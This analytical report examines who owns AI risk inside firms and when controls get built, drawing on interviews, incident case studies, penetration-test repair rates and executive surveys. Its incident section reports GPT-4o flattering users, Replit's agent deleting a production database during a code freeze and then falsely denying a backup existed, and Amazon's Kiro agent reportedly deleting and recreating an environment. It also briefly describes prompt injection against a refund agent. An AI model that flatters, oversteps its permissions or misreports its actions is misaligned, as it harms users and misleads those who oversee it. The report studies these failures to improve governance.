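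Rakova and colleagues found that performance reviews generally left out responsible AI work. Eleven of their 26 participants did this work as volunteers, and one said that fellow volunteers struggled to explain it in their evaluations. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), practitioners in a range of roles and industries described cultures that put speed, scale and measurable performance ahead of sustained thought about ethics.

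This evidence is about what people believe wins promotion. None of these studies compared the careers of people who shipped with those of people who held something back. The belief still matters because an engineer who expects no credit for a control has a reason to skip it, even if that expectation is wrong.

There is less evidence that demonstrations win approval than that launches do. The best example comes from one of Rakova and colleagues' participants, whose team built region-specific prototypes that were never meant to scale. The team had to keep saying so, and colleagues sometimes declared a model complete while the team was still validating it. The retailer's refund agent could similarly be declared complete too early, after ten friendly conversations in a meeting room. But this is one person's account, and it shows colleagues mistaking a prototype for a product, not someone building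 a career on demos.

Demonstrations can also help people doing risk work. Another participant took screenshots of an algorithm's bad outputs and sent them to influential colleagues to build support for responsible AI work. Others asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release.

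This makes sense if the trouble with protective work is that nobody can see it. A risk register entry about prompt injection is abstract, but a recording of the retailer's agent sending $300 to a tester who claims to be a manager is concrete enough for the head of customer service to understand in ten seconds. Without the test, people would see the harm only after an incident.

This approach has limits. Some failures look unremarkable on a screen, such as a tired reviewer approving one more refund, so a firm that funds work only on failures it has seen there will probably neglect them. The intern looking for proof that a safeguard paid for itself also had nothing to show. Rakova and colleagues' examples end with wider support or a new team, but they do not report whether the company fixed the model in the screenshot.

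Practitioners also win support by changing how they argue for risk work. One of Ali and colleagues' participants avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Others in the reviewed studies pointed to future regulation, or to customers who had asked for explanations of a model's decisions. These arguments work, but Deng and colleagues warn about those based on profit. A firm persuaded by them has agreed only to controls that are good for business, and practitioners in many studies thought the result was often superficial.

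### Whose job it is

Ali and colleagues' participants thought that product managers held the power because they controlled the schedule and the resources. But the product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed thought they were applying standards set by more senior people. Some, usually in larger firms, also assumed that other teams had already checked the product. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

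Together, the two studies describe ethics specialists and product managers who each reasonably rely on someone else. The specialist needs the product manager to make time for a test, while the product manager assumes that the specialist has done it or that an executive will decide. In risk management terms, the product may have no risk owner and the test no control owner, although everyone involved could name a person they thought was responsible.

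In other firms, people understand the work but don't want to do it. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, at companies ranging from a few dozen employees to more than 100,000. Some described departments that did not want responsibility for AI compliance and felt that another department should make sure they complied. These departments particularly disliked maintaining the documentation, which they saw as administration that distracted them from their main goals.

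Compliance teams were often cut off from operations and could do little to enforce anything. They were responsible for the risk work but did not understand the system well enough to do it, and the people who did understand the system had declined the task. Ten of the 15 participants said responsibilities needed to be clearer. Three mentioned AI councils or steering committees, which some firms had formed to bring the departments together.

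A department may have a good reason to refuse responsibility, since accepting it can mean taking the blame for controls that other people run. McCormack and colleagues do not report how many departments refused or what happened afterwards. They recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the figure of ten out of 15 may not apply to practitioners in general.

Their study also reports that bonuses at some companies depended on goals that included compliance certificates. Participants said this pressured staff to assess systems in a way that would pass, and that doing the bare minimum, or even lying, was possible and profitable. The theory of multitask incentives would predict this pressure when firms reward certificates rather than careful assessment. Some external auditors also discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report.

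A formal structure is not enough if it lacks authority. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four AI organisations, all with public commitments to responsible AI and established governance frameworks. None openly rejected the principles, but their governance structures lacked the power to change strategic decisions much when pressure was high. This fits Schmitt's prediction that a post without decision rights will not help. It is only a partial test, however, because the comparison includes no organisation whose governance structure had that power.

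### The people researchers miss

Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who had no responsible AI duties. The director had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including the director's own part of the business, for racial bias in its algorithms.

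The researchers then wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a study that recruits through responsible AI circles will miss many people, including managers who don't know the team exists and so can't say whether it is short of staff.

The direction of this distortion is unclear. Some of the missing people, like the director, will have problems they have not noticed. Others may work on teams where controls are so ordinary that nobody calls them responsible AI. The payments engineers who cap the retailer's refunds might consider the cap basic payment software and so not answer an advertisement for an interview about AI ethics.

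Other practitioners decline interviews out of fear. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four participants refused to be recorded. The largest gap in the research may be at frontier developers, whose staff researchers have rarely interviewed. Deng and colleagues ask researchers to study these developers, and note that most existing work concerns older predictive systems rather than generative AI.

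### What has changed since 2023

The recent studies are more encouraging. Deng and colleagues found that, from about 2023, researchers began to meet people with specialised jobs, such as responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Developers used to improvise fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats demographic groups differently. Many practitioners now describe an established procedure for it, and *Pragmatic Fairness* documents specialists with dedicated testing pipelines. Some organisations have mandatory checklists and internal audits. Documentation, which used to go unrecognised, now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets.

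Vaast (2025) interviewed the same 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and 2023. This study has the best design for detecting change, because a difference between the two rounds can't come from a change in who was interviewed. The practitioners perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This is still only their perception, and they may have heard about different things as they became more senior.

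Most of the other evidence for improvement compares different people in different years. Once firms hire fairness specialists, researchers can interview them, and they will naturally describe an established way of testing for fairness. Some of the apparent improvement therefore probably reflects a change in who was interviewed. I don't think this explains all of it, since the jobs are new and firms are paying for them.

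Some responsible AI work is still unofficial. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in *RAI Advocacy* (2025), interviewed 22 people who promote responsible AI inside large organisations, 16 of them at the technology company that employed two of the researchers. Only eight had the work in their job descriptions. Six others formally trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the remaining eight spoke up when an issue arose. The researchers deliberately included volunteers, so the proportions are weak evidence about the industry, but even a large company with a responsible AI programme still relied on employees doing some of this work voluntarily.

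It is harder to tell whether the new policies and posts cause firms to build more controls. The closest evidence is Smith and colleagues' survey, in which only 14% of respondents, or about 43 people, had carried out adversarial testing. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had 14.4 times the odds of having done so, after adjustment for industry and firm size. The difference in likelihood is smaller. If 5% of people without a policy ran such tests, for example, this ratio would imply that 43% of people with one did, which is a little under nine times the share.

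The policy may not have caused that large difference. A firm that worries about attacks is likely both to write a policy and to hire testers, and the same respondent reported on both. The results for incentives are more modest and perhaps more informative. Clear incentives were associated with audits and adversarial tests, which need money and other people's time. They had no statistically significant link with privacy precautions or transparency measures, which a product manager can often take alone. This is consistent with the idea that goodwill is enough for controls that need few resources, but that more demanding ones need management support.

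A team can meet a performance target for documentation without fixing the risks it documents. In several of the reviewed studies, practitioners feared that their work was turning into box-ticking, with documents written for compliance and fairness tests run for show. At the retailer, the team could accurately document the missing approval step for months while the agent kept paying refunds.

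## Incident reports and repair records: which controls existed before harm

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to tell. There may be better evidence after an incident, when the company may publish dates, describe its tests and announce a repair, and employees may leak documents that contradict its account. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough of this material to examine whether the firm knew about the risk, whether it had a control, who could have stopped the release, and what the firm built afterwards. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which had products and reputations to protect.

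### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives an unusually frank explanation of why nobody had stopped the update.

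OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But their work had not become part of the release process, and no test before launch measured sycophancy.

The tests that OpenAI did run were likely to miss the sycophancy. OpenAI trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the combined changes in the update weakened another training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at measures that included the same kind of rating. People often like a model that agrees with them, so a sycophantic model could do well in both training and the trial.

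Some expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, thought the updated model felt "slightly off". None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good ratings, and it launched the update, which it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, so outsiders can't tell who had the authority to decide or whether a tester could have appealed.

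OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. A similar test for sycophancy would not have been enough unless someone had the authority to act on a bad score.

OpenAI could have delayed the launch while it built a sycophancy test. Users already had a working version of GPT-4o, so a delay of a few weeks would only have made them wait longer for the update's improvements.

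Afterwards OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour that it could not measure precisely, even when users rated the model well, and it planned an opt-in trial phase for some releases. Only the return to the old model was complete when OpenAI announced these measures, which were still promises or work in progress. The best evidence that they worked would be a later release that OpenAI held back because of them.

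### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent writes and runs software on a user's instructions. In a July 18, 2025 post reproduced by The Stack, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, said the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that there was no backup. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, he was able to restore the data. The application was a demonstration, but the deleted data was real, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

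Software teams commonly keep a development database, where they can break things safely, separate from the production database that holds live data. Replit lacked this control and used one database for previews, testing and production, so an agent working on an unfinished feature could reach the live data. The only barrier was Lemkin's instruction to change nothing, which the agent ignored. Because agents can ignore written instructions, Singapore's regulator prefers hard limits.

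Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on July 20 that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reported that he promised a refund and a post-mortem, and said the team was working on separate databases, a staging environment for testing changes, and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. He also said users could restore a backup with one click. That feature existed before the deletion, but it was little use to the user because the agent had denied it was available.

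Masad said the team had worked over the weekend and already begun rolling out the separation. The engineers may have moved so quickly because they had partly built the feature before the incident raised its priority, or because it was easy enough to build in days. Both explanations reflect poorly on the company, but they describe different failures, and a ticket dated before July 18 would distinguish them.

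The evidence that the repair reached customers is better. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a test version of the feature, with a separate development database by default. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database.

An agent that wrongly deletes a table in the development database could still cause a loss in production, because Replit applies the agent's structural changes, including deleted columns and tables, to the production database when the user publishes the app. The separation does give the user a chance to catch the mistake before publishing, which Lemkin did not have.

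### Amazon's outages and the dispute over AI

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that helps customers track their cloud spending, stopped working in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Its sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that this outage and another had been "small but entirely foreseeable".

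Amazon published a rebuttal around February 20, 2026, according to *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026). Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an engineer uses) and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said no customer had asked about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

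Amazon sells AI agents to its cloud customers, so it has a commercial reason to blame the access role rather than the agent. But the dispute matters less for the question of controls than it seems to, because by Amazon's own account a permission limit was set too loosely before the interruption began. If the Financial Times is also right, the loose limit allowed an agent to carry out a drastic plan that a person might have reconsidered.

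Amazon's repair included "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a second person to review an engineer's access to a live system. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by an agent. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, but it is hard to say anything about the controls involved.

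The next outages were much larger. On March 2, 2026, Amazon's shopping site began showing wrong delivery times, and the company reportedly lost 120,000 orders. It reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on March 5. These figures come from *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, an account of press reports and internal documents in the trade magazine Canadian Occupational Safety.

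Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes what other reporters found in the company's documents. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. If CNBC reported the note accurately, Treadwell, who had the power to slow releases, knew that the controls were incomplete while engineers were already using the tools. However, he wrote the note after the outages, so it does not prove that he knew this before them.

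In a second rebuttal on March 11, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also admitted that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have. That containment failure would have done damage whether the bad advice came from software or a colleague.

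Accounts of the repair also conflict. According to the trade magazine, Amazon imposed a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 critical retail systems, which required engineers to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated checks. NDTV, drawing on a Business Insider report, said each change needed two reviews. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

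Both accounts can be correct if the reset covered every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI. In that case, the reset is a general software control that also catches AI mistakes, and counting it as a new rule for AI would be misleading. The reviews were also a temporary measure to maintain stability while Amazon strengthened its longer-term safeguards. They needed reviewers, and Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. Nothing in the reports connects those cuts to the outages.

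### Binance's loosened permissions

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) summarises the company's explanation that the thieves used a fake recruitment process and a tampered download for developers, and that Binance's internal AI tools then helped them reach the computers of its digital wallet engineers.

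A "zero-trust" policy, which keeps departments separate, had guided Binance's security since a breach in 2019, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). But co-chief executive Yi He said on November 28 that the company had loosened some permissions during that year's push to adopt AI. If this contributed to the theft, the firm had weakened a working control to make a new tool more useful.

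InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that Yi He thought the AI tool's broad access might be linked to the theft, but that investigators had not established the final technical cause. The published accounts do not state who owned the tool, who approved the wider permissions, or whether anyone objected.

The record of repairs is clearer. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*, reports that Binance rebuilt systems and retired credentials connected to the affected engineers. The company later restricted employees to the information they needed for their jobs and invited three outside security companies to audit it. InternetUA also describes a simulated phishing attack on staff. Seven employees failed and were warned that they could be dismissed if they failed again.

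### A restriction before release

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking software than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

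In this case, the developer identified a risk, limited access, and added further controls before it sold this class of model widely. This is close to the sensible kind of waiting, in which a firm that delays a control also delays the launch.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in presenting the model as too dangerous to release, since that sounds impressive, but the danger was not just marketing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The restriction came before any known large-scale harm from the model, so it was an early control, but nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without it.

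OpenAI also had extensive tests for dangers like cyberattacks in 2025, so the contrast with GPT-4o is probably not just a difference in how careful the two companies were. Developers can give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, and the possible harm is easy to explain to an executive. In April 2025 OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its users were giving the sycophantic model good ratings. Multitask theory would predict earlier controls for the danger that is easier to measure. The two cases fit that prediction, but they are too few to test it.

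### What the cases can and cannot establish

The four incidents do not all fit the idea that firms build controls late:

| Incident | Evidence that the firm knew of the risk | State of the relevant control beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Staff had discussed it | Research under way, but no release test |
| Replit, July 2025 | None published | Databases not separated; backup available |
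| Amazon's cloud division, December 2025 | An employee later called it foreseeable | Permissions existed, but one role had too many |
| Binance, October 2026 | None published | Access limits existed, but the firm had loosened some |

The first two firms lacked a control that they added or promised afterwards. The other two, Amazon and Binance, had controls that were too loose when the harm occurred, so a board that asked only whether a control existed would have been reassured. Amazon's March outages are harder to classify because the company disputes both the cause and the nature of the repair.

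None of these cases can tell how often firms fail to build controls, because they became cases only after something went wrong. Suppose 1,000 firms deploy refund agents and 40 of them suffer a serious fraud. Investigators find that 32 of the 40 had no payment cap. It is tempting to conclude that 80% of firms neglect this control, but the same figure could arise in very different ways:

| | Firms without a cap | Their chance of fraud | Firms with a cap | Their chance of fraud | Frauds without a cap, out of all frauds |
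|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps are common and work well | 200 | 16% | 800 | 1% | 32 of 40 |
| Caps are rare and useless | 800 | 4% | 200 | 4% | 32 of 40 |

In the first row, a fifth of firms lack a cap, and adding one cuts the risk of fraud by a factor of 16. In the second, four-fifths lack a cap, and adding one makes no difference. Investigators who look only at the 40 frauds cannot tell which row applies, however carefully they study each fraud. They also need to know how many of the 960 other firms had a cap.

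Publicity also distorts the sample. Lemkin posted publicly about Replit, and Amazon employees told a newspaper about a December outage that, according to the company, had prompted no customer inquiries. Without those employees, the Amazon case would probably not be on any list. A similar deletion at a private company would not become public if the user and engineers kept quiet, nor would a dangerous change that a reviewer quietly rejected.

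Hindsight also makes it harder to judge what a firm knew, because people who search for warnings after a failure usually find some. OpenAI's testers felt that the April update was slightly off, and the company now thinks it should have listened. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch. Ignoring the testers was a much worse mistake if they had doubts only about this update than if they had similar doubts about all five, because OpenAI could have learned little from doubts that testers raised every time. OpenAI could find out which was true by comparing its testers' notes on each update.

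The incidents are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. They show that a large AI developer launched a model without a test for a risk its staff had discussed, and that firms can make a repair within days when they want to. To estimate frequency, a researcher would have to choose the firms or launches before knowing how they turned out.

### How often firms fix the flaws they find

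Penetration tests come closer to that kind of sample. A firm hires testers to attack its systems and report any weaknesses, whether or not a criminal has exploited them. The testers can later check which ones the firm repaired.

Customers of Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, had fixed only 21% of the serious flaws that testers found in applications built on large language models, according to Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2025*. Across all the systems Cobalt tested, they had fixed 69% of serious flaws. Serious flaws made up 32% of the findings in the AI applications, compared with 13% overall.

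The gap of 48 percentage points is the most direct evidence here that firms leave known AI risks unrepaired, because a firm that has paid for a test and received the report can hardly say it didn't know. Cobalt sells these tests, so it has an interest in alarming figures. But it would also gain from making flaws in ordinary software look neglected, so its commercial interest doesn't obviously explain why AI looks so much worse.

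Age could explain some of the difference. Many firms began testing AI applications recently, and a flaw reported in November has had less time for repair than one reported in January. If firms fix 10% of their remaining flaws every month, they will have fixed 69% after 11 months (1 − 0.9^11) but only 19% after two months (1 − 0.9^2). If the AI flaws were on average much newer, a gap of roughly this size could appear even if engineers repaired both kinds at the same speed. The AI flaws are unlikely to have been that much newer, but a fair comparison would follow each flaw for the same number of days after the report.

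AI flaws can also be harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. If a web page leaks customer records, an engineer can usually correct the code and a tester can confirm that the leak is gone. But the weakness behind prompt injection lies partly in how the model treats text, and the firm may be renting that model from another company. The retailer could set up its agent to reject one fake note from a manager and then lose money to a reworded version.

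An open flaw does not always mean an uncontrolled risk. A retailer might leave its AI agent just as vulnerable to prompt injection but add a $50 payment limit. A strict tester would still record the flaw as unrepaired, although the worst consequence would be much smaller. Conversely, a developer could block the exact attack in the report and close the finding while a slight variation still worked. Because the repair rate measures only closed findings, a firm that wants to know about harm has to look at what an attacker could still do.

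In the same report, three-quarters of firms said they aimed to fix findings within 14 days, but the median time across all kinds of finding was 67 days. So firms also take much longer than they intend to fix ordinary software flaws. This median covers only the flaws that firms eventually fixed. If firms fix 21% of serious AI flaws and start with the easy ones, their median repair time could be short even though most of those flaws stay open indefinitely.

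The best way to report waiting times is to give the share of all flaws found in a given period that are still open after 30, 90 and 365 days, which keeps ignored flaws in the calculation. Cobalt's customers are also not a random sample of firms. They were worried enough to pay for a test, so they are probably more careful than average. But a firm may commission a test only because a customer or regulator demands one, and have little interest in the results.

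### Missing records on approval queues

Executives who complain of governance delays may mean either a queue for approval or a backlog of unrepaired flaws. A long approval queue may mean that the firm has too few reviewers, but the firm is still holding AI systems back until someone has reviewed them. A long backlog of unfinished controls on products that have already launched leaves customers exposed until the work is done.

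There is very little public data on approval queues. Amazon's reported reset, for example, required extra reviews on hundreds of systems, but the published accounts don't include how many changes waited, how long they took, or how many were rejected. Without these figures, it is hard to know whether the reviews caught dangerous changes or just delayed safe ones.

A firm could fill this gap without revealing anything sensitive about its products. By Little's law, the average wait in a stable queue equals the number of items in it divided by the number that leave each month. If 60 AI applications are waiting and reviewers decide 20 a month, the average wait is three months. The figure is misleading if staff give up and launch without approval, because abandoned applications also leave the queue. The firm would therefore have to count approvals, rejections, withdrawals and launches that skipped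 the review.

The most useful record would connect the two lists. For each launch, it would give the date someone identified a risk, the date a control passed its test, the release date, and the name of whoever accepted any gap between them. OpenAI's post-mortem comes closest. It gives exact dates for the rollout and the rollback but not for the first discussion of sycophancy, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company went two weeks or a year without a test after first discussing the risk.

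## Surveys: who firms say owns AI risk

Incident records cover only firms where something went wrong, and the company may not name the person who could have stopped it. Surveys reach hundreds of firms, including those that have had no incidents, but they collect opinions, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how.

In October 2026, the security research and advisory firm IANS and the executive recruiter Artico Search published a survey of chief information security officers (CISOs), who run their firms' cybersecurity. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports how 514 of them answered when asked which executive is primarily accountable for AI governance.

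The most common answer varied with the firm's annual revenue. Below $1 billion, it was the CISO, at 26%, followed by the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the firm's IT, at 20%. Between $1 billion and $10 billion, it was the CIO, at 38%, with the CISO at 11%. At $10 billion or more, it was a chief AI officer or head of AI, at 22%, followed by the CIO at 18% and the CISO at 7%.

Only 73 security chiefs came from the largest firms, so the chief AI officer's lead there is about 16 people to 13 and could easily be chance. The decline in the CISO's share, from about 65 of 249 people (26%) in the smallest firms to five of 73 in the largest, is much less likely to be chance. Smaller firms would plausibly give AI risk to an executive they already employ. But small firms without a security chief could not take part, so the 26% probably overstates how often small firms in general give the role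 to a security chief.

Between 15% and 19% of the security chiefs, depending on firm size, said that no single executive was accountable. Their firms may have neglected the question, or each business unit may own the risks of its own AI systems, as the three lines model recommends. The retailer's security chief, for example, could truthfully give this answer while the head of customer service owned the refund risk.

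IANS and Artico also asked about a head of AI security, which is closer to a dedicated AI risk role. About 65% of the largest firms had assigned one, but 47% combined the role with another leadership job, leaving 18% with a dedicated post. Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, contrasts the 65% with 6% of firms below $1 billion. That 6% counts only dedicated posts, and Hinton reports that another 38% of these smaller firms combine the role with another job. The fair comparison is therefore 65% with 44% for all heads of AI security, or 18% with 6% for dedicated posts.

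### Four meanings of ownership

In surveys, "ownership" can mean at least four things: setting AI strategy, approving purchases, governing AI, and answering for harm. At the retailer, the chief executive might decide to automate customer service, and the CIO might sign the contract for the refund agent. The CISO might write the rules for such agents, and the head of customer service might answer for any fraud. Four surveys could therefore each correctly report a different owner.

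Chief executives often see themselves as the owners of AI strategy. The consulting firm BCG surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors of companies with at least $100 million in revenue for *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026). It found that 47% of the chief executives said they took the lead on AI in practice, and 39% of the directors agreed. Fewer than 10% of either group thought a chief AI officer should lead. BCG asked who should be accountable, then asked who actually makes decisions, so part of any gap between ideal and practice may come from the different wording.

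The chief executives also thought that 35% of their performance evaluation depended on hitting targets for AI's return on investment, while directors put it at 27%. On either figure, the person most likely to set AI strategy has a measurable incentive to favour returns over controls, which is the problem described in multitask theory.

Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026) draws on interviews with 306 senior leaders responsible for AI strategy. The chief executive made the final decision on major AI investments in 40% of their firms, the CIO or head of IT in 23%, and the chief AI officer in 4%. Since 48% of the firms had a chief AI officer, the officer made the final decision in about one in 12 firms with that role.

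IBM, which sells AI software and consulting, found many more chief AI officers. According to its *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026), 76% of surveyed organisations had one, up from 26% a year earlier. The sample was 2,000 chief executives, according to People Matters' *76% of firms now have a Chief AI Officer* (2026). If the same firms had answered both times, at least half of them would have created the post within a year. A change in the sample, or in what people count as a chief AI officer, probably explains some of the rise. The 76% also doesn't match what outsiders can find in company disclosures.

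Chief AI officers report having limited power. IBM surveyed 1,667 chief AI officers and other executives with similar duties for *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (November 2026). Only 18% said they had full control over AI investment decisions. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) adds that 15% had full authority over AI workforce strategy. Full control is a high bar, since most executives need a finance chief or a board to approve large purchases. An officer without it might still be able to veto a dangerous launch, which matters more for risk.

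*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) is based on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries about which departments, rather than which executives, are responsible for AI governance. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, published it with Credo AI, which sells governance software. Privacy and legal departments each had primary responsibility in 22% of organisations, IT in 17% and security in only 5%. The responses date from spring 2024, so they offer little evidence of how firms have organised themselves since AI agents became common.

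A department that governs AI may still own none of the risks, because it can write the rules while other managers decide what to launch. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, asked a question closer to risk ownership when it polled more than 3,400 people on who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), 28% named the board or executives, 18% the CIO or CTO, and 13% the CISO, while 20% did not know. ISACA reports that 38% of European respondents named the board or an executive and 20% did not know.

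ISACA did not ask who decides how much risk to accept, which is also part of owning a risk. The head of the retailer's security team might expect to be blamed for a fraud without having had a say in the refund limit.

ISACA also found that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Some of the 56% may not work closely with the people who would halt it. But *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), by the security and compliance auditor Schellman, describes a similar problem in which most firms can name someone who owns AI risk, but few know what happens when the risk becomes an incident.

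### How often ownership is unclear

Several survey sponsors asked whether there was a clear owner rather than who the owner was. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders in various countries, and 37% described ownership of AI-related leadership decisions as inconsistent or unclear (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*).

Where AI was highly integrated, 85% reported clear ownership or formal governance, compared with 26% where the organisation was still exploring AI. Firms may appoint owners as they use more AI, or firms with clear owners may find it easier to adopt. Firms that are only exploring may also have very little AI to own. Because formal governance alone was enough to count, the 85% could include firms with a written policy but no owner.

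Pearl Meyer, which advises companies on executive pay and leadership, surveyed 116 people in May and June 2026. In *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test*, Thies and Jayne (2026) report that 48% of respondents said their organisation consistently had clear executive ownership of AI decisions. The figure was 53% among directors and 57% among staff below the top executives, but 34% among the top executives.

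Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, suggests that top executives are the least convinced because they deal with the practical work of introducing AI. But the people below them are often even closer to that work, and they were the most confident group. They may assume that someone above them has settled the matter, like the product managers in earlier interviews who trusted that colleagues had already approved the product. The sample included only about 35 top executives.

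Pearl Meyer's earlier survey, which attracted more attention, asked respondents to choose the leadership level where managing AI required "the most attention and capability" (Jayne and Thies, 2026, *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not*). This question was not really about ownership. Of the 11 directors who took part, five chose the top executives, five chose the level just below and one chose business leaders. The 41 top executives were more divided: 32% chose their own level, 22% the level below, 27% business leaders and 17% the heads of functions such as finance and legal.

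Gerut (2026), in *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*, presents these as answers about who owns AI and who is accountable for AI strategy. The sponsor's summary, Pearl Meyer's *Boards say the C-suite owns the AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*, reports that 90% of boards believe responsibility "clearly sits with the C-suite". That figure represents ten of the 11 directors, and five of those ten had picked a level below the C-suite. Combining the same two levels for the executives gives 54%, so the groups may still differ, but 11 directors are far too few to represent boards in general.

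In this comparison of the main surveys, quotation marks show a sponsor's own wording, and the other questions are paraphrases:

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico, reported by Hinton | 514 security chiefs | Which executive has primary accountability for AI governance? | CISO 26% below $1 billion; CIO 38% from $1 billion to $10 billion; AI chief 22% above that; no single executive 15–19% |
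| IAPP and Credo AI, Sentinella and colleagues | More than 670 people, spring 2024 | Which function has primary responsibility for AI governance? | Privacy 22%, legal 22%, IT 17% |
| BCG | 351 chief executives, 274 directors | Who "actually sets" strategic decisions about AI? | The chief executive, according to 47% of chief executives and 39% of directors |
| Verdantix | 306 AI strategy leaders | Who makes the final decision on major AI investments? | Chief executive 40%, CIO 23%, chief AI officer 4% |
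| IBM, May | 2,000 chief executives | Does the organisation have a chief AI officer? | Yes, 76% |
| IBM, November | 1,667 AI leaders | Do you have full control over AI investment decisions? | Yes, 18% |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, security and privacy staff | Who is ultimately responsible if AI causes harm or serious error? | Board or executives 28%; don't know 20% |
| Conference Board, reported by Sugue | 775 leaders | How clear is ownership of AI-related leadership decisions? | Inconsistent or unclear, 37% |
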